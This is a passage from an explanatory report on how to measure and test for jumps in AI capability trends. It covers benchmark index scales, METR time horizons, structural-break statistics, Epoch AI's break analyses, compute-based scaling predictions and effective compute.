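An index such as the ECI combines many benchmarks, which softens the effect of any single pass mark, but its units are set by convention. The expected score depends only on α(C − D), the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) shows that all expected scores stay the same if one doubles every capability and difficulty and halves every slope, or if one adds 50 to every capability and difficulty. The paper fixed the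 scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now sets GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

The choice of unit and zero point does not change how many years ahead of trend a jump is. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes the gain and the prior rate by the same factor, and adding a constant changes neither.

The S-shaped curve in the equation matters more. With this curve, a model needs as much extra capability to go from 75% to 90% on a benchmark as to go from 50% to 75%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, where going from 75% to 90% takes only 60% as much extra capability as going from 50% to 75%. The two versions accounted for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores, so neither is preferable on fit. Lewis thinks this choice affects details more than the broad picture.

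In measurement theory, the type of scale determines how its values may be changed. Beaujean explains in *Unmuddled Measurement* that a ratio scale, such as length, allows only multiplication by a constant, while an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, also allows adding a constant. An ordinal scale only ranks things, so it allows any change that keeps the order. If AI capability is ordinal, we can replace the 145 in the worked example with 121, which makes the model 0.9 years late, or with 10,000, which makes it 987 years early.

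Some features survive any continuous, strictly increasing change of scale, f. If capability y truly jumps at some moment, f(y) jumps at the same moment, and if y does not jump, neither does f(y). If f is also smooth, with a positive slope, a sudden change in the rate of progress survives as well. The size of a jump does not, and nor does gradual acceleration:

acceleration of f(y) = f″(y) × (rate of y)² + f′(y) × (acceleration of y).

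When y rises at a constant rate, f(y) accelerates wherever f curves upwards, so regular doublings look like acceleration when measured in hours. The function f must be continuous and strictly increasing. A pass mark is neither, so it can create or hide a jump.

The relative size of two jumps between OpenAI models depends heavily on the scale. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Measured in time horizons, it was about thirty times as large, according to Lewis. Yet many people were less impressed by the step to GPT-5 than by the step to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable. They also warn that their data on the older models are sparse.

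Lewis also worries that the scale itself may have become distorted. The many new benchmarks that appeared in 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. Most of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models are strongest. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in the ECI could therefore come partly from a change in the tests. The equation gives each benchmark its own slope to correct for sharper tests, but the correction works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. METR's tasks may have a similar break between very short software actions and longer projects, so the two measures may not confirm each other independently. Lewis calls the evidence for this distortion far from conclusive, though it would be consistent with the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark.

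### Units with a meaning outside the test

Lewis concludes that general capability can be ranked but has no good y-axis. Commenters on his essay noted that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others, and that the logarithm of the time horizon gives a straight line. Lewis accepts that the correlation supports ranking models on a single scale, but replies that the straight line does not show whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. Epoch AI makes a stronger claim for its own index, saying that ten points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale and that a change in slope means faster or slower progress.

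A more promising defence is to measure something people already value instead of general capability. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Vaintrob distrusts the share of tasks solved on a mixed benchmark, because whoever chose the tasks also decided how much each bit of progress would count. If a model suddenly solves 60 more of 300 mathematics problems, it may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one trick that all 60 required. Vaintrob is more comfortable with quantities that exist outside the test, such as time horizons, the profits an AI agent earns, or how much faster people work with AI.

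Hours have such a meaning, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but the hours a task takes depend on who is timed. Lewis notes that METR's engineers did some tasks from METR's code about ten times as fast as the outside professionals it hired. If experts were ten times as fast on every task, the size of a jump in years would not change. If their advantage grows with the length of the task, the ratios between task lengths depend on whose times are used. Lewis also gives a reason to prefer doublings to hours. The time people need seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a steady gain in ability would produce a steady series of doublings.

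Success odds, the ratio of successes to failures, have the firmest mathematical basis, because doubling them means the same thing at every level. Ratings like those in chess are based on these odds, and a player's strength at chess is nearly the same thing as the odds of winning. In other work, the odds of success are less closely tied to how useful a model is. A model that goes from 90% to 99% reliability raises its odds elevenfold, from 9 to 99. This may be worth little to a company that still has to check every answer, but a company that can stop checking at 99% may save most of its costs.

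What customers will pay for an upgrade directly measures what it is worth to them, but not how much more capable the model is. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI's progress, but they also reflect competition, subsidies and how quickly companies learn to use a new model. In the worked example, the jump is 11.4 years for a customer who pays in proportion to the length of task a model can complete, as on the linear scale. For a customer who pays a fixed premium each time that length doubles, it is a year and a half.

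## Fitting trends after the fact: start points, curves and tests for a break

In the worked example, a straight line through the scores for 2023, 2024 and 2025 reaches 130 in 2026, so the model that scored 145 is 15 points above trend, a lead of a year and a half. Someone who looks back a year later will probably fit a line to all four scores. Least squares, the usual method, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the line and the scores. That line starts at 97 in 2023 and rises by 14.5 points a year. It reaches 140.5 in 2026, so the same model is only 4.5 points above trend, a lead of less than four months.

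The second gap is smaller because the new score helped to determine the line. For least squares the relation is exact:

gap after refitting = (1 − h) × gap from the earlier line.

The quantity h is the new score's leverage, which depends only on the dates. For the newest of n equally spaced scores, h is (4n − 2) ÷ (n(n + 1)). With four scores, h is 0.7, so only 30% of the gap remains after refitting. With seventeen, h is 0.22 and 78% remains. One new score hardly moves the line on a long record, which is why Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos alone should have little effect on anyone's best guess at the trend.

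Other fits make the gap smaller still:

| Curve and years used for the fit | Gap between the 2026 score and the curve |
|---|---|
| Straight line, 2023 to 2025 | 15 |
| Straight line, 2023 to 2026 | 4.5 |
| Straight line, 2024 to 2026 | 2.5 |
| Quadratic curve, 2023 to 2026 | 0.75 |
| Two straight lines that meet in 2025 | 0 |

The gap in the last row is zero only because the fit already includes a change of slope, from 10 points a year to 25, so a small residual doesn't show that progress was steady. The first row is the right one for judging a jump because it alone compares the 2026 model with what people could have extrapolated before its release. The other rows describe the record in hindsight.

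### Start dates and METR's doubling times

The estimated doubling time in METR's time-horizon data depends a good deal on the start date. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and published new estimates of the horizon's doubling time (METR, 2026).

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
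| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, with a horizon 1.3 doublings longer. If the trend doubles every 196 days, Opus 4.6 arrived about six months early. If it doubles every 131 days, the model was three months early, and if every 89 days, six weeks.

All of these baselines have problems. The 196-day figure averages the slow early years with the fast recent ones, so it is not the rate before an acceleration. A trend that starts in 2024 is closer to the current pace, but it is based on few models, and an analyst may have chosen that year because the curve seemed to bend there.

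Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper, although the models were the same. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which lowered the start of the line and raised its end. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The confidence intervals for the two doubling times since 2023 overlap widely, at 129 to 211 days for the old tasks and 107 to 161 for the new ones.

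The newest measurements, where people look for a break, are the most uncertain. In March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had lengthened recent models' horizons by up to a quarter, and reanalysed the same runs in other ways. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon stayed the same, the step between the two models would shrink from 1.3 doublings to about 0.6. METR had no reason to think the high scores on the public tasks were illegitimate, and took the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can matter. Most of the other reasonable analysis choices also shortened the newest horizons. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the metric's main authors had already warned that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

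### The choice of curve

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* reached a different conclusion from METR's data by fitting a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to slow. The paper presents a plateau as plausible, not certain.

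A sigmoid looks almost exactly like an exponential at first, so small changes in the data can greatly change its estimated ceiling. METR gives this as a reason not to fit a sigmoid before growth has visibly slowed. The fit also minimised squared errors in the horizon rather than in its logarithm, which gave the few models with the longest horizons most of the influence.

Later results did not fit the sigmoid. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The longest horizon METR had measured for a model released by June 2025 was about two hours, and Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours the following February. A straight line on a logarithmic scale would have predicted those eight months much better, although both curves could describe the earlier data.

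### How tests for a break work

A line with a bend always fits the data at least as well as a straight line, because the straight line is the special case in which the bend is zero. A better fit alone is therefore not evidence of a break. Statisticians test whether the fit improves by more than it usually would by chance.

The classic method is the Chow test, from a 1960 paper by the economist Gregory Chow. It requires a date fixed in advance. The analyst fits one line to the whole record, then separate lines to the scores before and after the date, and calculates

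F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) ÷ (n − 2k)].

S is the sum of squared residuals from the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the two separate lines. n is the number of scores, and k is the number of parameters in each line, which is two (a level and a slope). A large F means that splitting the record reduced the error far more than two extra parameters normally would.

The worked example has too few scores for this test, because two separate lines pass exactly through its four points, so n − 2k is zero and F is undefined. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, F must exceed about 200 to be significant at the usual 5% level with five scores, 19 with six and 3.8 with seventeen. On short records, the test therefore has little power, meaning it will usually miss a real break unless the break is very large or the data have almost no noise.

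Analysts of AI progress rarely fix the date in advance. They look for the date at which a bend fits best, which raises the risk of a false alarm. If they tested ten dates, each with an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) describes the standard remedy, which is to calculate the F statistic at every candidate date, take the largest and compare it with critical values derived for a maximum. These are higher than the critical values for the Chow test (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes).

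The search also has to exclude dates near either end, where one of the lines would be fitted to almost no data. The manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle*, a command that runs such tests, cites a recommendation to exclude 15% of the record at each end. In a four-year record, this excludes roughly the last seven months, so the method cannot detect an acceleration that has just begun.

Searching for the date also makes the new rate less certain. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement in experimental research with that of human experts, calculated F at every model's release date and found a break in December 2025. Its main measure doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months after it, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months for the later doubling time. Holding the break date fixed narrowed that interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months. Both intervals are well below 14 months,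 so the acceleration holds either way.

A common alternative is to compare the straight and bent lines by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every parameter:

BIC = n × ln(S ÷ n) + (number of parameters) × ln n.

The fit with the lower value is better. A bent line has two more parameters than a straight one (the second slope and the date of the bend), so it is better only if it reduces the first term by more than 2 ln n.

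All these methods understate uncertainty when scores depend on one another, as they do in a frontier series. A model enters the series only by beating the previous record, and companies build new models on older ones. One lucky discovery can therefore raise every later score, which looks much like a break in the trend. According to the MIT notes, the Chow test needs a correction when errors are correlated over time. *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change* (Harvey and Leybourne, 2013) studies how to date a break when the form of this dependence is unknown. With fewer than twenty records, there is little data for estimating that form.

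### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

The best-known break in the AI record comes from Epoch AI's analysis of 149 models released up to December 2025. Epoch AI kept the 17 that had set a record on the ECI and fitted two connected straight lines to them, trying 5,000 possible meeting points. The best fit had the lines meeting on 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

The evidence for a bend was moderate. BIC fell from 50.4 for the straight line to 47.0 for the bent one. The better fit lowered BIC by about 9, but the penalty for two extra parameters, with 17 scores, added back 5.7. Epoch AI converts the net difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which makes the bent line about 85% probable for someone who had thought the two equally likely. Even this may be too high, because BIC penalizes the date of the bend like any other parameter, while a free choice among thousands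 of dates can fit more noise.

The size and date of the change were less certain than its existence. When Epoch AI refitted the lines to random resamples of the data, the estimated new rate was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the old one in 90% of the refits. 90% of the estimated dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024.

Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, beginning in October 2024. Other estimates for the same metric differ widely. Ho and colleagues compare METR's original seven-month doubling time with the four months METR had suggested for 2024, which is an acceleration of 75%. Korenblit, a student, reported in a forum comment that a bent line fitted to METR's data put the break in early 2024 and made the later slope more than seven times the earlier one. But when he combined the straight and bent lines to get the best predictions, the bent line received only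 64% of the weight, which he called "a lean, not a clear win".

### Eight curves and unseen data

The 2025 analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one. If progress had been speeding up smoothly, the bent line would still have fit better, but the bend would not have marked any particular event. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built on WeirdML.

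One curve was a straight line, and another was a line that could bend once. Five others allowed growth to speed up smoothly, ranging from a slight upward curve to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The eighth used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models, so both the level and the slope could differ.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Before comparing the results, it chose errors over the following six months as its main criterion. This is a harder test than BIC, because a curve that bends to follow noise in the early data will usually predict later data badly.

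On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best overall. Epoch AI's reported jump and steeper slope for reasoning models come from these fits. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. The broad conclusions held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, one of which corrects for more frequent releases. However, several smooth curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

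Because the split groups models by type, nobody has to search for a date. But it relies partly on hindsight. By April 2026 it was well known that reasoning models had done well, but a forecaster in mid-2024 would not have thought to separate them from other models. The study is good evidence that progress on these measures sped up, and weaker evidence that reasoning was the cause. Epoch AI notes that companies began to use more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by reward) within the same few months.

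### A break before the first reasoning model

The date of the ECI break is odd if reasoning models caused the acceleration. OpenAI released the first of these models on 12 September 2024, five months after the fitted break and about three weeks after the end of Epoch AI's 90% range for the break's date.

Part of the explanation may be geometric. Two lines that have to meet cannot represent a jump. Suppose the true series jumps by J at date τ and then grows faster than before by c points a year. Extended backwards, the new line crosses the old one at

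τ − J ÷ c.

In Epoch AI's figures of September 2026, the jump is 4.7 points and the slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year, so the lines cross in early February 2024, 0.6 years before the first reasoning models. A fit without a jump would tend to put its bend between February and September 2024, a range that includes April.

There is also some evidence that progress sped up before September. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4 in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 nearly a year later, by only 0.3 points. Over the following year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, the non-reasoning record rose by 11 points. The published rate of 6 points a year is therefore an average of a nearly flat year and a fast one.

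GPT-4 strongly affects that average. A least-squares line through the other nine non-reasoning records rises by 10.8 points a year. Leaving GPT-4 out keeps the modest jump in September 2024 at about 5 points, but reduces the difference in slope between reasoning and other models from 7.8 points a year to 3.4. Reasoning models therefore more than doubled the rate of progress if GPT-4 is included, but raised it by only about a third if it is not.

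Leaving GPT-4 out is hard to justify as a general rule, since the series would then start at the end of a plateau. Including older models also supports a slower early rate, such as the 8.3 points a year in the 2025 analysis. But GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 121 to 130, and a conclusion that depends this much on one model should come with a wide range. The flat year may mean GPT-4 was far ahead of its time and other companies needed a year to catch up. In that case, some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 was a return to normal after a pause. Reinforcement learning may also have improved some models before any company sold one as a reasoning model.

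### Whether two indices share one artefact

The ECI and METR's time horizon both accelerated in 2024, but Lewis's objection about the mix of benchmarks may apply to both, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Epoch AI points out that the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. WeirdML, the measure that did not accelerate, allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools.

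*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a related change in how benchmark scores vary together. It used principal component analysis, which finds the factor that explains the most variation between models, then a second factor, and so on. On a set of four benchmarks, the share explained by the first factor peaked in early 2024 and then declined as the second became more important. The ECI uses one number to describe a model's capability, and that description seems to have become less accurate at about the time the ECI's growth rate rose. The test for the date is weak because each value in the series reuses all but one of the data points behind the previous value, and the paper warns that its method can confuse a gradual trend with a sudden change.

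Ho and colleagues tested whether tuning models to well-known benchmarks had inflated capability estimates. If it had, estimates from the benchmarks that companies advertise should be higher than estimates from those they ignore. The difference was 0.12 units on the study's scale, less than three months of progress at the average rate, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size. Tuning to advertised benchmarks therefore probably does not explain a near-doubling of the growth rate. The result does not rule out a real improvement confined to skills that most benchmarks happen to test.

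This is good evidence that progress in programming and mathematics has accelerated, and METR's metric adds some support because its tasks and unit differ from the ECI's. The evidence for an equal acceleration in other kinds of work is much weaker, since few benchmarks outside those fields cover enough years.

### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect a change. They generated artificial models and benchmarks, made capability grow twice as fast from a chosen date, and fitted a line with one bend to the estimated scores. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, the method detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long.

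The method also raised many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has recently doubled in speed, and that the method never misses a real doubling. After an alarm, the probability is

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 23%.

Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look more closely. They call their detection method ad hoc and suggest that the statistics of sequential testing offers better ones. The artificial data also made detection easier, because they typically included dozens of models a year, all scattered independently around the trend.

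On real data the same procedure found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards. The researchers had set a threshold of 2, so this did not count as a detection, but the 0.05 shortfall means little given how uncertain both slopes are. The matching date does not independently confirm Epoch AI's result, because the ECI grew out of this work and uses largely the same benchmark data.

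### Naming the trend in advance

The simplest safeguard is to choose the measure, scale, start date and curve before the new scores arrive. In the worked example, an analyst at the end of 2025 could write down a forecast of 130 for 2026 and 140 for 2027. The 2026 score of 145 would then be 15 points above that forecast, regardless of any curve fitted later. The 2027 score would help to distinguish a one-time jump from a change of slope, because the index should reach 155 if it returned to its earlier rate and 170 if it kept rising by 25 points a year.

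The baseline also has to stay fixed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that if analysts keep adding new models to the baseline, a steady acceleration raises the trend along with the scores. Progress could then become many times faster without departing from the latest trend. Fitting the baseline to a stated period avoids this, although a short period makes the estimated rate less precise.

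Analysts who already have the data can at least show how much the answer depends on their choices. For the ECI, they can report the slopes with and without GPT-4, and for time horizons, the doubling times from several start dates. Keeping some later models out of the fit, as Epoch AI did in April 2026, compares curves more fairly than checking which one passes closest to all the points.

Epoch AI's September 2026 update contains a usable forecast of this kind. It extends the line for reasoning models to 170 points on 1 January 2027. For a model that sets a new record on that date, the 90% interval is 166 to 176. About one such model in twenty should score above that interval by chance, so a single score of 178 would be weak evidence of a new break. Several records in a row above the interval would be much stronger evidence, provided that Epoch AI had not changed its method or benchmarks.

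## Comparing a model with what its training compute predicts

A trend line over time gives a new model the same forecast whether its developer used twice as much computing power as for the last model or a hundred times as much. The compute-scaled trend accounts for this difference by predicting the new model's score from its training compute. The size of the discontinuity is the residual, the gap between the actual score and the predicted one.

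In the worked example, the index rose by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute between 2023 and 2025. The 2026 model used 100 times as much compute as the 2025 one, so this trend predicts a score of 120 + 2 × 10 = 140. The model scored 145, 5 points above that. Five points corresponds to half an order of magnitude of compute, so the model did as well as the trend predicts for one with 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times its compute. The model was 15 points above the trend over time, and extra compute accounts for 10 of those points.

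This calculation assumes that compute produced all the earlier progress, which the data cannot confirm. Between each of the first three models and the next, a year passed and compute rose tenfold, so steady improvement in algorithms would have produced the same scores. If better algorithms supplied a third of the 10 points gained each year, a tenfold increase in compute would add only 6.7 points, the prediction for 2026 would fall to about 136.7, and the residual would grow to 8.3. Real records have the same problem. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports that METR's time horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

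### The power law

For pretraining loss, the curve usually has the form

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c.

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, L − c, is the reducible loss. It equals a at one unit of compute, and the exponent b determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Taking logarithms gives log(L − c) = log a − b log C, so a plot of log(L − c) against log C is a straight line.

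In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of just 0.093 in small language models. At that value, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss, so a modest gap in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A model whose reducible loss is 10% below the line performs as well as a model on the line with about 3.1 times its compute.

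### Early tests on PaLM, BIG-Bench and GPT-4

In 2022 Google tested for discontinuities in PaLM, a language model it had trained at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers drew a line through the scores of the two smaller models, extended it to the largest, and counted the tasks on which the largest model beat the line by set margins. Each model is roughly eight times the size of the one before, so the line predicts about the same gain in score from the second increase in size as from the first.

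Two points always lie on a line, so this test cannot show how noisy the scores are. If the three scores have independent errors of the same size, the error in the residual is about 2.5 times the error in one score. For a task with 100 questions and accuracy near 50%, the residual's error is about 13 percentage points. A margin of 15 points would then flag roughly one such task in nine even if none had really jumped.

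Averaging across tasks reduces this noise. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* reports that average performance on 58 BIG-Bench tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of scale. A single task can jump without moving the average off its trend if other tasks score lower than predicted. The starting model also matters. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* notes that the step from GPT-3 to PaLM looked much larger than the step up to GPT-3, although the earlier step covered a larger ratio of compute. If a model scores below the level its compute predicts, its successor's step will look larger than it should.

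The BIG-Bench project had its own labels for tasks, "linearity" and "breakthroughness". *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives the formulas. Let R be the gap between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the worst score came from a larger model than the best one, and let d stand for the differences between successive scores as models grow. Then

linearity = R ÷ √(mean of d²),

breakthroughness = R ÷ √(median of d²).

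One large step raises the mean of the squares a great deal and the median hardly at all:

| Scores, from smallest to largest model | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 40 | 2.2 | 40 |

Neither formula accounts for how much compute separates the models. The scores in the worked example have a breakthroughness of 4.5, compared with 3 for four equally spaced scores, but much of the last step's size is due to the lack of a model trained with 1,000 units of compute. If such a model had scored 130, breakthroughness would still be 4.5, compared with 4 for five equally spaced scores. Breakthroughness is also undefined for the most dramatic jumps, where every model but the largest scores zero, because the median is then zero.

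*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) used these labels to pick 12 linear and 6 breakthrough tasks. Accuracy rose gradually on the linear tasks, but on the breakthrough tasks it rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1). A forecaster could not have told from the loss curve alone which tasks were about to jump.

GPT-4 was a large jump when progress is measured over time, but its performance was close to what its training compute predicted, at least on the measures OpenAI tried to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) places it in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom tenth. Yet OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after training began, without using partial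 results, and measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data.

OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It used the relation

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are positive constants. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Most predictions were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

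OpenAI could use a problem in the test only if every model, including the smallest, solved it at least once in a large number of attempts. The fit therefore excluded any skill that the small models lacked entirely, and these are the skills people most often call discontinuous. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. The report contains no advance prediction for the bar exam, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-4's jump on that exam was on trend.

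### How well compute predicts particular skills

Forecasters often work in two stages, predicting loss from compute and then a test score from loss (*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, 2025). The second stage is much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The setup also mattered, as a test of common-sense questions gave a clean curve in one set of experiments and an irregular one in another. Some of the apparent irregularity comes from narrow data, since one task seemed to have no trend until Lourie and colleagues looked at models with a wider range of losses.

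A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this as the reason such scores are hard to predict. Better prediction methods can shrink a residual without any change in the models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast accuracy from the losses on individual tokens, and across 66 tasks it did 44% better on average than the usual S-shaped curves.

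A developer usually trains a large model only once, so a jump may also be partly due to chance. On a counting task, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* found that performance improved smoothly with model size under some random seeds and abruptly under others. The share of runs that learned such a skill rose gradually with size, even where a single series of models showed a jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that abilities also appeared suddenly and at unpredictable points during training, based on ten runs at each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Nobody has repeated frontier training runs often enough to learn how much chance matters at that scale.

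To judge a residual, one needs to know how far ordinary models stray from the line. The best evidence comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, who analysed 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They took the logarithm of each model's odds of answering correctly and fitted

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual.

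Dividing a residual by the slope converts it into a compute multiple, M = 10^(residual ÷ slope). In the worked example, M = 10^(5/10), which is the 3.2 found above. Mertens and colleagues found that even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, the model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as the one at the 10th. If these differences follow a bell curve, about a fifth of models would beat the line by a factor of 3.2 or more, so the 2026 model in the example is unremarkable by this standard. Frontier models may vary less, though, since many of the 809 models were small.

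The same regression shows how much of a frontier advance compute can explain. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best score rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, while compute grew about 5,000-fold. Compute alone predicts a gain of 2.9, and shared improvements in algorithms and the developers' own methods should have added another 1.0. GPT-4.5 therefore did worse than its compute and developer would suggest, which a chart of scores over time would not have shown.

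The slope of such a line may be too steep. Companies have reason to put the most compute behind methods that did well in small trials, so large models tend to have better algorithms too. If the line is fitted to compute alone, its slope will include some of the algorithms' effect. The line will then predict too high a score for the next large model, making the residual too small.

### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

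A single compute multiple is enough to describe a new method's savings only if the method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the savings from the most important methods change with scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. Most later refinements gave small savings that did not grow with scale.

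If reducible loss falls as C^(−b) with the old method and as C^(−b′) with the new one, the compute saving grows in proportion to C^(1 − b/b′). With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute raises the saving by 58%.

Such a method could look unimpressive in a small test and then produce a large residual in a big training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that in its own small-scale experiments, methods whose benefits depend on compute did nothing or slightly reduced performance. Small trial runs like OpenAI's could miss such an advance if the company applied the method only in the final model.

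In the worked example, a new method could have given the 2026 score a one-time boost of 5 points, or it could have made each tenfold increase in compute worth 12.5 points instead of 10. Either change would produce a score of 145. The scores would differ after the next hundredfold increase in compute, when the first change would give 165 and the second 170.

The evidence for growing savings comes from very small models. The largest Transformer in Gundlach's experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the estimates for large models extrapolate over about five orders of magnitude of compute. The article describes growing savings as plausible but argues that better training data also explains much of the gain.

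### Effective compute and its circularity

Forecasters calculate effective compute as a product:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the idea to a 2020 report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. In an example from Open Philanthropy, one operation with 2025 algorithms is worth ten with 2020 algorithms.

The measure is useful for planning but less so for detecting discontinuities, because analysts usually infer efficiency from the scores. A model's position on the horizontal axis then depends on its score, so it cannot deviate from the line. In the worked example, the 2026 model used 10,000 units of compute and scored 5 points above the line. An analyst can say that its algorithms were 3.2 times as efficient, which gives it 31,600 units of effective compute. The line then predicts its score of 145 exactly, and the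 residual disappears. The same would happen with a score of 200, since the analyst would infer a million-fold efficiency gain.

Ho and colleagues write capability as k × log(compute) + b, where b is a model's algorithmic quality. They estimate k from families of Llama models with the same training method and assign whatever compute does not explain to b. This is a reasonable way to measure efficiency, which they estimate improves about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. It cannot also test whether a model was discontinuous, because any jump beyond what compute predicts is counted as algorithmic quality.

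The comparison is circular unless the expected efficiency comes from a source other than the new model's score. One option is to fix a yearly rate of improvement in advance, but Epoch AI found published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its own guess is 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives 16 to 60. A reader commented that the high figure comes mainly from a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms.

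The uncertainty matters a great deal in the worked example. Let efficiency normally improve by e orders of magnitude a year. Effective compute then grew by 1 + e orders a year before 2026. The 25-point gain equals 2.5 years of that progress, so it required 2.5(1 + e) orders. Hardware supplied 2 and the normal improvement supplied e, which leaves

2.5(1 + e) − 2 − e = 0.5 + 1.5e

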